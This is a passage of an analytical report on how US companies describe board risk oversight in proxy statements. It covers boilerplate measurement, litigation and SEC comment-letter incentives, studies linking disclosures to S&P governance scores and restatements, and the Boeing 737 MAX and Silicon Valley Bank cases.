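Take two invented sentences from different companies:

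- The risk committee met nine times last year.
- The risk committee met four times last year.

Each text has eight different words, and the two share seven. Multiplying the two counts for each word and adding the results gives 7. Each arrow has a length of √8, so the similarity is 7 ÷ (√8 × √8) = 7/8, or about 0.88. The Jaccard coefficient, a simpler measure, divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. Here it is 7/9, or about 0.78.

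Both measures rate the sentences as nearly identical, but the sentences differ in the one word a shareholder would want to know. The measures work better on long documents, where a few informative numbers affect the score less, but even there a high score shows only that the wording is similar.

A second approach measures how many phrases companies share. The accounting working paper *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) applies it to three-word phrases in the "Risk Factors" sections of 10-Ks. It counts a phrase as common if it appears in 10% to 90% of those sections in the same industry. A sentence is standardized if it contains at least ten common phrases, or if common phrases make up at least 10% of its three-word phrases. A section's score is the share of its words in standardized sentences.

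The two invented sentences each contain six three-word sequences and share three of them ("the risk committee", "risk committee met" and "times last year"). If those three were common in the industry, the method would classify both sentences, including their numbers, as standardized.

The same researchers measured specificity separately. They used a program to count the names of people, organizations and places, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money, then divided the total by the length of the text. The correlation between this measure and the standardized wording was only 22%, so a company can be vague in its own words or copy a sentence full of names. The program doesn't count how many times a committee met, so anyone measuring specificity in descriptions of boards would have to add that.

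A disclosure that matches other companies' filings suggests copying or a shared template. But if researchers compare it with the company's own filing from the year before, a match may only mean that the company's arrangements have not changed, in which case repeating the text is accurate.

### Copying, templates and the cost of drafting

Companies seldom write the disclosure from scratch. According to the 2018 working paper, large accounting firms give clients templates based on similar companies' filings. A director at one of the four largest firms told the researchers that his firm keeps a database of 10-K passages and the SEC's comments on them, and uses it to estimate how likely a client is to receive a comment. Labrador's review also helps spread good examples, because companies see pages from admired proxy statements in it while preparing their own.

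In *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking*, McClane (2019) studied copying in 2,751 prospectuses from initial public offerings between 1996 and 2015. He observes that lawyers new to this work are sometimes surprised that cutting and pasting is the skill they use most. He found that 10% more boilerplate was associated with legal fees about $65,000 lower on average, but not with faster deals, fewer amendments or less scrutiny from the SEC.

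But companies that used more boilerplate also tended to sell their shares for less than the market would have paid, losing as much as $5 million to $6 million for each extra 10% of boilerplate. McClane thinks the best explanation is that companies use boilerplate as a substitute for investigating. A company can skip some of the investigation, or keep something sensitive obscure, if it is willing to accept a lower share price.

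The same reasoning applies to Item 407(h) disclosures, although the prospectuses don't contain them and a few paragraphs in a proxy statement can't save anyone $65,000. To write accurately about how a particular board handles risk, someone has to question the directors and the head of risk, agree on wording with all of them, and check every fact again the following year. Copying last year's text and updating the committee names takes an afternoon. Vague wording is also less likely to hurt the company in a proxy statement than in an IPO, where investors are pricing a business they hardly know.

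Some legal scholars defend standard wording on the grounds that experienced readers learn exactly what a familiar clause means, so it conveys its content quickly and reliably. They made this argument about contracts, where a clause creates the right or duty it describes. The sentence "the audit committee oversees financial risk" only describes a practice, and two companies can both publish it even if their audit committees do very different amounts of work.

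### Why vague wording is safer in court

An investor who sues over a disclosure has to show that it was false or misleading and that the falsehood was material. "Our board takes an active role in overseeing risk" is difficult to attack on either ground. It is arguably true even if the directors spent only one hour a year on the subject, and because nearly every company writes something similar, judges tend to doubt that a reasonable investor would have relied on it. Lawyers call such statements puffery. "The safety committee reviews every plant each quarter" is easier to challenge, because a plaintiff can use the committee's calendar to disprove it.

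A company can describe a risk in generic terms and still defeat a lawsuit over what it left out. The online furniture retailer Wayfair warned in its IPO prospectus of intense competition from furniture stores, department stores, online marketplaces and others, but did not name Overstock.com, a rival with a similar business. When analysts pointed this out some months later, Wayfair's shares fell by more than 11%, and investors sued, claiming that the company had deliberately left out its main competitor. A federal court in New York dismissed the case, *Dingee v. Wayfair*, in May 2016.

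McClane calculates that half of Wayfair's risk factors contained language copied from other companies' recent offerings, compared with an average of 32% for risk factor boilerplate across his sample. The Wayfair case concerned competitors rather than the board, so it is only an analogy for Item 407(h). The Supreme Court's 2021 Goldman Sachs decision also gives companies a reason to use generic wording, because it lets them argue that a statement was too generic to have moved the share price.

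The 2018 working paper tests the idea on a larger scale. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies' forecasts from lawsuits if "meaningful" warnings accompany them. A congressional report on the act said boilerplate warnings would not be enough. To see whether judges enforce that standard, the researchers identified 144 lawsuits in which a judge had explicitly ruled on whether the warnings were adequate. They matched these to 231 10-Ks from 2006 to 2015 and compared the rulings with the length, specificity and standardization of the risk factors.

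Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in vagueness lowered the probability of an unfavorable ruling by 13.7%, and the same move in length lowered it by 7.6%. The result for length became statistically weaker once the researchers controlled for the topics the companies discussed. Standardized wording had no significant effect on rulings. The effect of vagueness came mostly from leaving out the names of people, organizations and places, and much less from leaving out numbers.

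Court opinions suggest why companies write long risk disclosures and reuse the same wording. One judge supported a ruling in favor of Motorola by noting that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another court approved a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to language that an appeals court had accepted, which gives lawyers a strong reason to copy that language again.

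McClane found that 10% more boilerplate in some parts of a prospectus went with a 1.5% to 4% higher probability of a lawsuit over the offering. This seems to conflict with the working paper's finding, but both could be right, because his study covers who gets sued and the working paper covers who wins one particular argument after a suit has begun. Neither proves that the wording caused the outcome. Careless companies may both copy more and get into more trouble, and vague risk factors may have had other merits that the researchers did not measure.

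Neither study covers the board's description of itself. The 1995 act also gives that description less protection, because the act protects forecasts and the description is mostly about how the board works now. A company can't count on a warning elsewhere in the filing to excuse an inaccurate description, so it has even more reason to promise little.

In a speech in February 2026, Atkins blamed litigation for the length of risk factors. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) reports that he wants companies to concentrate on risks distinctive to their business instead of having to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency." The changes he has in mind may include a new safe harbor, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chair Signals Support for State Corporate Law Competition*. A safe harbor limited to risk factors would change nothing for companies drafting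 Item 407(h) disclosures.

### What SEC staff ask for

The SEC's staff sent comment letters about board leadership and risk oversight to at least 27 companies between August 31 and September 30, 2022, according to *SEC Staff Seeks Enhancements to Governance and Risk Oversight Disclosures* (2022), a client alert from the law firm Covington. *Comment Letter Trend* (2023), from the law firm Orrick, counted at least 36 such letters in all of 2022.

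According to Covington, Cicely LaMothe, then a senior official in the SEC division that reviews filings, said the staff had noticed that Item 407(h) disclosures often vary little across industries and risk profiles. A bank and a drug company face different risks, so if their boards' descriptions look alike, at least one probably leaves out something important.

Orrick found that the letters commonly asked companies to explain:

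- why the full board kept direct oversight of certain risks, particularly cybersecurity and sustainability, instead of assigning them to a committee;
- over what periods the company evaluates risks, and whether it applies different standards to more immediate ones;
- whether it consults outside experts about future threats, and how often it reassesses its risks;
- how the board works with management on existing and emerging risks;
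- whether there is a chief compliance officer, and to whom that person reports;
- how risk oversight fits with the procedures that bring information into the company's public filings.

In some letters, the SEC asked for more. Shannon (2023), in *SEC focuses on Item 407 board governance disclosure*, quotes one in which it asked whether the board's independent chair could require the board to consider a risk or could override the chief executive on it. From the answer, shareholders would learn something about power on the board that a matrix of committees leaves out. In another letter, the SEC cited a company's sustainability report and asked how the company's proxy statement dealt with the board's role in overseeing climate risk.

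These questions are better than the rule's own, but the staff could do little to insist on good answers. They cover compliance officers and time horizons, which Item 407(h) doesn't mention. The staff told companies that the letters were not meant to create new disclosure obligations, and generally asked for changes only in future filings. Some companies replied that they would enhance their disclosures. Dunshee (2022), in the blog post *Corp Fin Comments*, written for corporate lawyers, found it striking how far the questions went beyond the rule, but thought them harmless enough that some companies might agree just "to make it go away". The letters also reach few companies, since 36 a year is fewer than one for every hundred listed companies.

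The letters may also have made disclosures uniform in a new way. Each recipient got much the same questions, and the SEC publishes its letters. Orrick advised all companies to consider the six subjects in their next proxy statements, and Covington expected companies that had not received a letter to change their disclosures to avoid getting one. LaMothe had cautioned that staff comments were not a "mechanical blueprint", but companies could easily use the six questions that way.

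Corporate Board Member's *New SEC Letters Prove Agency Is Serious About Transparency* predicted that boards might have to use less boilerplate and that more detailed explanations of risk would become standard. Three years later, 56% of the S&P 100 described their risk management process, including the periods over which they assess risks, which the SEC staff had asked about. That figure comes from Labrador, which gives no earlier one for comparison, and nobody has shown that the letters caused the disclosures. If they did, they added a topic to the standard format. A company could answer the staff's question with "We assess risks over the short, intermediate and long term," which would fit any company in the index.

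The staff's reviews of risk factors show a similar problem. The 2018 working paper examined 33,725 annual filings, of which 1,607 had drawn a comment letter about risk factors. In a random sample of 200 of those letters, the most common complaint was a lack of specificity. Yet companies whose wording resembled that of others in their industry were less likely to get a letter. The effect was small, a reduction of about 0.5% between the 25th and 75th percentiles of similarity, but it held among companies that had received some SEC letter that year, which meant the staff had reviewed their filings.

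Wording that was generic across the whole market brought no such advantage. The researchers suspect this is because SEC reviewers specialize by industry and come to see its usual wording as normal. A bank that writes like other banks would then attract less attention than one that writes something unusual, even if the unusual text is better. The researchers also found that SEC staff asked companies to add a risk factor in 57 of the 200 letters and to remove one in only 7, so review tends to make filings longer.

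### Shareholder pressure and repeated text

If companies write boilerplate because nobody pushes them to do better, stronger shareholders might improve the text. Ganguly and colleagues tested a similar idea using 4,453 shareholder proposals from 1997 to 2015 on corporate governance matters such as directors, executive pay and voting rules.

The researchers concentrated on votes close to 50%. Comparing companies with strong and weak governance would be misleading, because the same hidden causes may affect both their governance and their writing. A company where a proposal won 51% is probably much like one where it won 49%, so later differences between the two groups are plausibly due to the result of the vote. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and they call this version "fuzzy" because the votes are only advisory. Earlier research that Ganguly and colleagues cite found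 that companies carried out 31.1% of the proposals that passed and 3.2% of those that failed.

Companies reused more of their old text after a shareholder proposal narrowly passed. For votes within ten percentage points of the threshold, passage raised the Jaccard similarity between a company's 10-K and its earlier ones by 0.026, about 0.3 standard deviations. Within five points, the increase was 0.043, or about half a standard deviation. The 10-Ks also grew longer, but this effect appeared only in the ten-point group. For example, Cisco, where a proposal had passed by one percentage point, reused most of the first page of its risk factors, while Exxon Mobil, where one had failed by 0.6 points, changed much more.

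Ganguly and colleagues conclude that better governance makes disclosure more boilerplate, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They compare each company with its own past, and a company that has just settled a dispute with its shareholders may have less to change. Most companies where a proposal passed never carried it out, so their governance may not have improved. The study, like the 2018 working paper, also concerns the 10-K, not the proxy statement. Still, it does not support the hope that pressure on a company will by itself produce fresher text.

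### Two theories of what the text should look like

Institutional theory, a branch of sociology, explains why organizations in the same field become alike. They follow the same laws, imitate others when they are unsure what to do, and hire advisers with the same training. Following common practice also protects them from criticism, whether or not the practice works well. On this view, Item 407(h) disclosures should become similar, and any remaining differences should reflect a company's industry, law firm and auditor more than the quality of its board.

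Signaling theory, from economics, predicts that well-run companies will try to stand out. If investors can't see which boards are good, a good board loses by being lumped in with the rest and gains by revealing something about itself that a poor board could not easily copy. Let b be the benefit to a company of making a certain statement, c(good) its cost to a company with good oversight, and c(poor) its cost to one with poorer oversight. The statement separates the two groups if:

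c(good) < b < c(poor)

The number of committee meetings can work this way. A company whose risk committee meets often can easily publish the figure, while one whose committee rarely meets would have to hold more meetings or risk a lawsuit to report a similar number.

The statement stops distinguishing good companies from poor ones if poor companies also benefit on balance from making it. Every company then makes it, as has largely happened with the matrix of committees, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1. The signal also fails if even good companies expect the statement to do them more harm than good, because then no company makes it. Fear of litigation can have that effect, since a company with an excellent board may still worry about missing a meeting one year and having its own words quoted against it.

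Ganguly and colleagues describe a related dispute among researchers about governance in general. Some expect strong boards to insist on informative disclosure, while others expect strong governance to substitute for disclosure, because shareholders who trust the board have less need to be told what it does. If the second group is right, some of the best boards may write boilerplate, and a reader who marks companies down for it will misjudge them.

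The common outline of the 2025 disclosures fits institutional theory better than signaling theory, but it doesn't rule out signaling. Companies can use the same three-part format and still differ in the few facts they add, as Fortive does by describing its directors' expertise. To find out whether those additions come from better boards, researchers need a measure of oversight that doesn't depend on the company's own description.

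## Whether the text reflects the quality of oversight

Credit rating agencies produce something close to an independent grade for a company's board. They judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and companies show them documents that shareholders never see. One agency, Standard & Poor's (S&P), gives companies a score for "management and governance", which it keeps private except for insurers. Beasley, Branson and colleagues (2020), in *Are required SEC proxy disclosures about the board’s role in risk oversight substantive?*, compared companies' 2015 scores with what they wrote in their proxy statements. S&P supplied the scores on condition that individual companies' scores stayed anonymous.

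### How S&P grades a company

S&P's analysts usually visit the company, question its managers, and read documents such as board minutes, strategic plans and reports on the largest risks. They then rate the company on 15 factors. Eight concern management, including how comprehensive the company's risk management is, and each can be positive, neutral or negative. The other seven concern governance, and two of them cover the board's ability to oversee risk. A governance factor can only be neutral or negative, because S&P thinks good governance cannot make up for a weak business.

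The marks produce one of four grades:

- Strong companies have at least five positive marks for management and no negative marks at all.
- Satisfactory companies have at least three positive marks for management and no negative marks at all.
- Fair companies have a negative mark for governance, or a mixture of marks that fits none of the other grades.
- Weak companies have five or more negative marks for management, or a severe failing in governance.

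The researchers had scores for 2,073 US companies, but only 668 were public and had the financial data they needed. Of these, 81 were graded strong. They kept all 81 and added 81 satisfactory and 81 fair companies with the same mix of industries, choosing the largest available because strong companies tend to be large. They left out weak companies because only seven had the data, and none made a suitable match.

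### What the strong companies wrote

Beasley and colleagues drew up a list of eleven practices from professional guidance on risk oversight. Two of the researchers separately read each company's risk oversight passage and gave it one point for every practice it mentioned. They settled disagreements by rereading the text, often with a third member of the team. They also counted the words in the passage as an alternative measure.

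The point score is presented as a measure of specificity, but it counts the subjects a company mentions more than the checkable facts it gives. A company earns a point for writing that its board is responsible for risk oversight, and another for mentioning "risk culture" in any way. Reporting top risks to the board earns the same point whether it happens once a year or nine times.

Strong companies mentioned an average of 4.62 of the eleven practices, compared with 3.54 for satisfactory companies and 3.63 for fair ones. The gaps between strong companies and each other group are statistically significant at the 1% level, which means that gaps this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the grades made no difference. Satisfactory and fair companies did not differ significantly. The typical passage was about 340 words long at strong companies and about 280 at the others, a weaker difference.

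Companies with different grades also differ in other ways, so the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a higher grade change with each factor while holding the others fixed:

ln(odds of the higher grade) = a + b × (practices mentioned) + controls

The controls were the company's size, debt, share return over the past year, and how much its earnings and share price fluctuated. The estimate of b for strong versus satisfactory companies was 0.321, so each additional practice multiplied the odds that a company was strong rather than satisfactory by e^0.321, or about 1.38.

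Longer passages were also associated with a strong grade in this comparison. But when the researchers included both measures in the same equation, the number of practices still predicted a strong grade (b = 0.286) and the number of words did not. In the model covering all three grades, length had no significant effect even on its own.

### Likelihood ratios for single statements

The study also allows a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio, with S&P's grade as the stand-in for good oversight. The first two columns of figures in the table give the share of companies whose proxy statements mentioned each practice. The ratio is the share among strong companies divided by the share among satisfactory ones. The probability is how likely a reader should think it is that a company is strong after seeing the practice mentioned, if the reader started out thinking strong and satisfactory were equally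 likely.

| Practice mentioned | Strong | Satisfactory | Likelihood ratio | Probability of strong | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board is responsible for risk oversight | 93.8% | 87.7% | 1.07 | 52% | No |
| Board delegates oversight to a committee | 53.1% | 46.9% | 1.13 | 53% | No |
| A named manager leads risk management | 21.0% | 18.5% | 1.14 | 53% | No |
| Management has its own risk committee | 28.4% | 13.6% | 2.09 | 68% | Only at the 10% level |
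| Particular managers own particular risks | 17.3% | 8.6% | 2.01 | 67% | No |
| Board receives a report on top risks | 71.6% | 45.7% | 1.57 | 61% | Yes, at the 1% level |
| That report comes at least once a year | 54.3% | 38.3% | 1.42 | 59% | No |
| Risk management covers strategic risks | 55.6% | 49.4% | 1.13 | 53% | No |
| Risk management feeds into strategy | 45.7% | 30.9% | 1.48 | 60% | No |
| Company considers its risk culture | 2.5% | 3.7% | 0.68 | 40% | No |
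| Board helps set the appetite for risk | 7.4% | 8.6% | 0.86 | 46% | No |

An acknowledgment that the board is responsible for risk oversight gives a reader almost no information about the quality of that oversight. It raises a probability of 50% to only 52% (odds of 1.07:1), and the underlying difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The report on top risks is more useful, and is the only practice in the table on which strong and satisfactory companies clearly differ. Disclosing one moves the odds that a company is strong to 1.57 to 1, or 61%. Silence about such a report, which occurs at 28.4% of strong companies and 54.3% of satisfactory ones, lowers the probability from 50% to about 34%.

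A management risk committee has the highest ratio, 2.09, which puts the probability that a company is strong at 68%. But this ratio is based on only 23 strong companies and 11 satisfactory ones, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher. The ratio for managers who own particular risks is based on even fewer companies, 14 strong and 7 satisfactory.

Even odds also overstate the chance that a company is strong. Among the 668 public companies with data, 277 were satisfactory and 81 were strong, so a reader choosing between those two grades should start with a 23% probability that the company is strong. Mentioning a report on top risks raises that probability to 31%. Mentioning a management risk committee, the strongest signal in the table, raises it to 38%, which still leaves the company more likely to be satisfactory than strong. These estimates assume that the smaller satisfactory companies,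 which the study left out, wrote much the same things as the larger ones.

The reader also can't simply multiply the ratios, because companies that mention a report on top risks tend to mention its annual frequency too (the correlation is 0.61). Multiplying 1.57 by 1.42 gives 2.2, but much of that counts the same evidence twice.

### How much the study proves

S&P's grading rules make it hard to read the result as evidence about boards. Companies graded strong or satisfactory must have no negative governance marks, and a governance mark can't be positive. If the analysts followed the rules, all 162 companies in the table had identical marks on all seven governance factors, including the two on risk oversight, and differed only in how many positive marks their managers had earned. So the study's clearest finding is a difference between companies with very good management and companies with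 good management. The practices that differ most fit this reading, because a management risk committee and managers who own particular risks are parts of risk management.

Differences between boards should show up in the comparison of strong with fair companies, since only the fair group includes companies with negative governance marks. In the main sample, the regression shows no significant difference between the two groups, with b estimated at 0.141 and a standard error of 0.125.

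Beasley and colleagues suspect that company size is hiding the effect, because they could not find enough large companies with a fair grade. The typical strong company had assets of about $31 billion, and the typical fair company about $4 billion. They describe the average strong company as about 25% larger than the average fair one, which understates the gap because the 25% is a difference between logarithms. Size predicts the grade so well in this sample that little variation is left for the disclosure to explain.

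To get around this, the researchers repeated the test on the 33 companies in three industries (finance, communications and utilities) where company size did not differ significantly between grades. In this sample, the number of practices did distinguish strong companies from fair ones. But with only three or four companies per grade in each industry, even huge differences in size can fail to be significant. In communications, the typical strong company had about 28 times the assets of the typical fair one. The paper also marks the estimates for strong against satisfactory and strong against fair companies as significant at the 1% level, though they are only about 1.8 and 2.1 times their standard errors, which would normally mean about 4% and 2%. This check is weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason to repeat the study on a larger sample.

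The choice of statistical test matters too. For the main measures, the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value when the effect goes that way. This is defensible when theory predicts a direction, but here signaling theory predicts a positive link between the text and the score, while institutional theory predicts none. In the model covering all three grades, the result for the number of practices meets the usual 5% threshold on a one-tailed test (about 4%) but not on a two-tailed one (about 8%). The comparison between strong and satisfactory companies meets the threshold on both tests.

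The lack of weak companies limits the study, and no test can correct for it. Investors would most like to identify the boards that would miss a disaster, and they would look for them among companies with S&P's lowest grade. A satisfactory company, by definition, has no negative marks. The ratios in the table therefore show how well the text separates good companies from very good ones. The ratios for negligent boards could be much higher, or no higher at all if those boards copy the standard wording.

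The comparison may also be circular, because S&P's analysts read proxy statements too. If a detailed disclosure impressed them, the score would partly reflect the text it was supposed to check. An S&P representative told the researchers that the risk oversight passage would be only a minor input, which is plausible given how much else the analysts see. Even so, a company that is good at describing its processes may both write a strong disclosure and impress the analysts when they visit, regardless of how well its directors oversee risk.

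Beasley and colleagues concede that the score is "imperfect, at best" as a benchmark, because only three of its 15 factors deal directly with risk management. They also accept that they may have misread some disclosures, but argue that random mistakes would make a real link harder to find, which is generally true. They see no reason why companies without rated debt, which S&P does not score, should oversee risk differently.

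The finding about reports to the board is the most robust. When the researchers grouped the eleven practices under five headings and used two-tailed tests, only the heading for reports on top risks was significant across all three grades. In the comparison of strong and satisfactory companies, those that mentioned such a report had roughly three times the odds of a strong grade. The comparison with fair companies also showed a weak effect.

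The study also concludes that the SEC's decision to leave the content open gave better companies room to distinguish themselves. The data can't settle that, because every company in the sample wrote under the same open rule. If the SEC had required all of them to state whether the board receives a report on top risks, investors would have learned the answer for the 28% of strong companies and roughly half of the others that did not mention one.

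### A later test using accounting errors

A company's accounts offer a check that doesn't depend on a rating agency's opinion. If a company has to restate its accounts, meaning correct them after publication, something went wrong that a careful board might have prevented. *Tempering Financial Reporting Risk through Board Risk Management* (2023) applies this test to 441 large US companies outside finance and utilities.

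The researchers scored each proxy statement from 0 to 3, using a scale from earlier work on tax planning. A company earned one point each for stating that the board is responsible for overseeing risk management, for reviews at least once a year, and for involving the board in matters such as risk appetite or risk culture. They then examined the accounts for 2011 to 2014, which gave 1,506 annual observations.

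Companies later restated 7.9% of the accounts in the group that scored 0 and 2.4% in the group that scored 3. After controls for size, debt, the makeup of the board and many other factors, each extra point was associated with a restatement rate 1.7 percentage points lower, a difference equal to 29% of the average rate. Companies with higher scores were also less likely to report a serious flaw in their financial controls and tended to use auditors with more clients in the same industry. The disclosure's word count again predicted none of these.

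It is encouraging that the results agree despite the different scale and outcome. But only 165 of the annual observations had the top score, so the 2.4% is about four restated years, perhaps from fewer than four companies. The researchers also scored proxy statements from around the end of 2014 and applied those scores to the previous three years, after checking a sample of 2011 statements and finding little change. The results therefore don't show that an investor could have predicted the errors by reading the text beforehand. The researchers describe their work as a study of association that cannot establish cause.

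The study is not a full replication either. Both it and the S&P study have ties to the accounting department at North Carolina State University. Its scale also gives credit for mentioning risk appetite or risk culture, which strong companies in the S&P study mentioned slightly less often than the others. Restatements concern only one risk, that the accounts are wrong, and are little evidence of how a board handles the safety of a factory or a product.

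### Oversight structures and later losses

Some researchers have studied the structures that companies disclose, such as a risk committee, rather than the wording of the disclosures, to see whether companies with such structures run into less trouble. *Essays on corporate risk governance* (Ormazabal, 2011) covers the years 2000 to 2006, before the SEC required companies to describe risk oversight. Companies that disclosed more structures had less volatile shares and lower credit risk than companies that disclosed few or none. Their shares also held up better on the worst days of the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

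Ormazabal also found that when legislators took steps on risk management, share prices rose more at companies without such structures. Investors may have expected those companies to gain from being pushed to adopt them. Both results count against the view that the structures were only for show, but they come from a period when having and disclosing a risk committee was voluntary.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, required large listed banks to set up a risk committee of the board. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) compared banks that already had one with banks that set one up because of the law. The share of banks in their sample with a risk committee rose from about 5% in 2003 to 71% in 2018.

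Risk did not fall afterward at the banks that the law forced to create a committee. Banks that had chosen to have one were less exposed to extreme losses on their shares, although their share prices fluctuated more from day to day. The results were better where the committee's members had more expertise in risk. An outsider could therefore learn something about a bank from its decision to form a committee in 2005, but much less from seeing the same committee in a 2018 proxy statement. The members' expertise might still have been informative, but Item 407(h) does not require companies to disclose it.

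Even the voluntary committees have a mixed record. Stulz and colleagues found no sign that large banks with a risk committee in 2006 fared better in the crisis than those without one. This seems to conflict with Ormazabal's result, though he counted several kinds of structure across many industries, while Stulz and colleagues examined one committee in a few dozen banks. They also interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees and concluded that the committees monitor management actively, but that tasks required by regulators take up much of their time. Chairs are unlikely to say that their own committee approves whatever management proposes, so their complaint about regulators' tasks is probably better evidence than their praise.

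*The Influence of Board of Directors' Risk Oversight on Risk Management Maturity* (Ittner and Keusch, 2015) uses confidential survey answers, rather than published disclosures, from 297 listed companies in 28 countries to examine how far boards took part in assessing and monitoring risks. Boards were least involved where nobody had formally assigned them the job, more involved where committees held all the responsibility, more still where the whole board held it, and most involved where both the board and its committees had defined duties. Having a dedicated risk committee made no detectable difference.

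Ittner and Keusch found that firms with more involved boards tended to have more mature risk management, and that firms with more mature risk management tended to have less volatile shares and smaller extreme losses. They found no direct effect of the board on these risks, only an indirect one through the work of managers. A rating dominated by management factors, like S&P's, may therefore reflect some of what a good board achieves, though only after managers have acted on the board's oversight.

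The formal assignment of duties mattered in the survey, but it is easy to report. Nearly all the companies in the S&P study stated that the board was responsible for risk oversight, and about half added that the board had delegated the work to a committee, with little difference between the grades.

Even the report on top risks, the most informative item in the S&P study, may mean little in practice. In an article about his research for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, Keusch wrote that companies do not typically invite risk officers to board meetings and that chief executives are arguably selective in what they share with directors. A company can truthfully say that its board receives an annual report on top risks even if the chief executive has removed the worst ones from it.

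## Two disclosures later checked against internal records: Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank

Outsiders can rarely compare a company's description of its board with the board's own records, but two disasters made this possible. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, shareholders obtained board minutes and other internal papers and sued. After Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve, its supervisor, published a review of the failure and confidential letters it had sent the bank. Both companies had described their boards in proxy statements, where Item 407(h) requires companies to describe the board's role in risk oversight.

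### What Boeing told its shareholders

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on March 10, 2019. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of false readings from one sensor.

Boeing's *2018 Proxy Statement* (2018) appeared seven months before the Lion Air crash. Its next proxy statement, *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2019), went out on March 15, five days after the Ethiopian crash. Boeing probably wrote most of the 2019 document before the Ethiopian crash, but by then it had more than four months to consider what the Lion Air crash meant for its board.

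The two risk oversight passages are almost identical. Each explains that senior managers handle risk from day to day and that the board oversees them. Each then lists examples of what the committees do:

- The Audit Committee evaluates risk management practices and oversees risks in accounting, legal compliance and cybersecurity.
- The governance committee deals with succession planning and transactions with related parties.
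- The Finance Committee looks at debt, insurance, pension investments and the use of cash.
- The Compensation Committee considers risks from pay.

Neither passage contains the word "safety". Apart from trivial edits, Boeing made two changes in 2019. It added being "the best in aerospace" to its stated mandate, and it added the chief financial officer to the list of executives who periodically meet privately with the Audit Committee.

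The repetition may have been accurate, since the board records suggest that Boeing's arrangements had stayed the same.

The 2019 proxy statement listed ten areas of experience that Boeing considered in director candidates, including manufacturing, marketing and public policy, but not safety. By August 2019, Boeing's *Corporate Governance Principles* included safety in a similar list. The proxy statement mentioned the 737 MAX in a graphic comparing its efficiency per passenger mile with that of a hybrid-electric car.

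### What the board's records showed

The shareholders brought a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. They made a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 Delaware case. To win, shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real effort to set up a system for monitoring risk or by ignoring clear warnings from the system they had.

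Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on September 7, 2021, that the claim against the directors could proceed. She described a board in which no committee was responsible for overseeing airplane safety and no committee's charter mentioned it. The Audit Committee was the main body for risk, but it focused on financial risks and did not regularly discuss safety.

According to the opinion, the full board had no regular schedule for discussing airplane safety either. No procedure required managers to report safety problems to the directors, so the directors heard about safety when management chose to raise it. Employees had voiced concerns inside the company, but it had no established way to pass them on to the board. The directors first convened to discuss the Lion Air crash 25 days after it happened, on November 23, in an optional telephone call.

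This account comes from a ruling on a motion to dismiss. In deciding whether a case can proceed, the judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in their favor. Many of the allegations were based on Boeing's own documents, which makes them more credible, but part of the case relied on what the documents did not contain. Minutes are short summaries, so directors may have discussed safety without anyone recording it.

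In the *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected to how the ruling portrayed them. They called the record before the court "partial" and said they were confident in what the full record would show. The parties settled for $237.5 million before trial, so no court tested that claim.

The allegation that the board had no safety committee is the easiest to check. Boeing's *Audit Committee Charter* (2014) lists the committee's main purposes as overseeing the accounts, legal compliance and the auditors. The proxy statements list five standing committees and don't mention airplane safety in describing their duties. It is harder for outsiders to establish how often directors discussed safety.

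### Which of Boeing's statements informed readers

One of Boeing's most informative sentences appears outside the risk oversight passage, in the biography of Dennis Muilenburg, who was both chief executive and chairman. In both years Boeing described him as the "principal intermediary between management and the Board's independent directors." This fits the plaintiffs' account of a board that depended on management for news about safety. Boeing presented the role as one of his qualifications, and also said that the lead independent director regularly met other senior managers. A careful reader could have asked whether the board would hear bad news that the chief executive preferred not to pass on.

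Much of the rest was accurate but uninformative, such as the statement that managers handle risk and the board oversees them. Boeing also reported that its Audit Committee met 11 times in 2017 and 10 times in 2018, but this doesn't show that the committee spent any of that time on airplane safety.

If the plaintiffs' allegations are true, two of Boeing's statements were misleading by omission. Boeing wrote that the board and its committees "regularly review strategic, operational, financial, compensation, and compliance risks". Most readers would assume that an airplane maker's operational risks include crashes. Boeing also wrote that the board regularly assessed significant risks when it reviewed strategy and long-range plans, including major new development programs. The 737 MAX had been such a program, but according to the opinion, the board had focused on its cost, schedule and production.

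"Misleading" here describes the effect on a reader and is not a legal finding, since the Delaware case concerned the directors' conduct, not the wording of proxy statements. Boeing would also have had a defense, because it introduced the committees' tasks as "examples" and so never claimed the list was complete. That word kept the passage literally true, but it also meant that a reader who saw no mention of safety could not tell whether no committee had the job or Boeing had picked other examples.

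In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court held, in a case about an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business. Zurn applied that principle to airplane safety. Item 407(h) does not require companies to identify those risks, so a board can comply with the SEC's rule without mentioning the central risks that Delaware law requires it to monitor.

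### What SVB told its shareholders

SVB took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors and put much of the money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Under SVB's *Risk Committee Charter* (2022), the risk committee appointed the chief risk officer, evaluated the officer's performance, set the officer's pay and could dismiss the officer. The officer had to report regularly to the committee on the company's top risks. On paper, this is close to what a shareholder would want, because it gave the directors a source of information that did not depend entirely on the chief executive.

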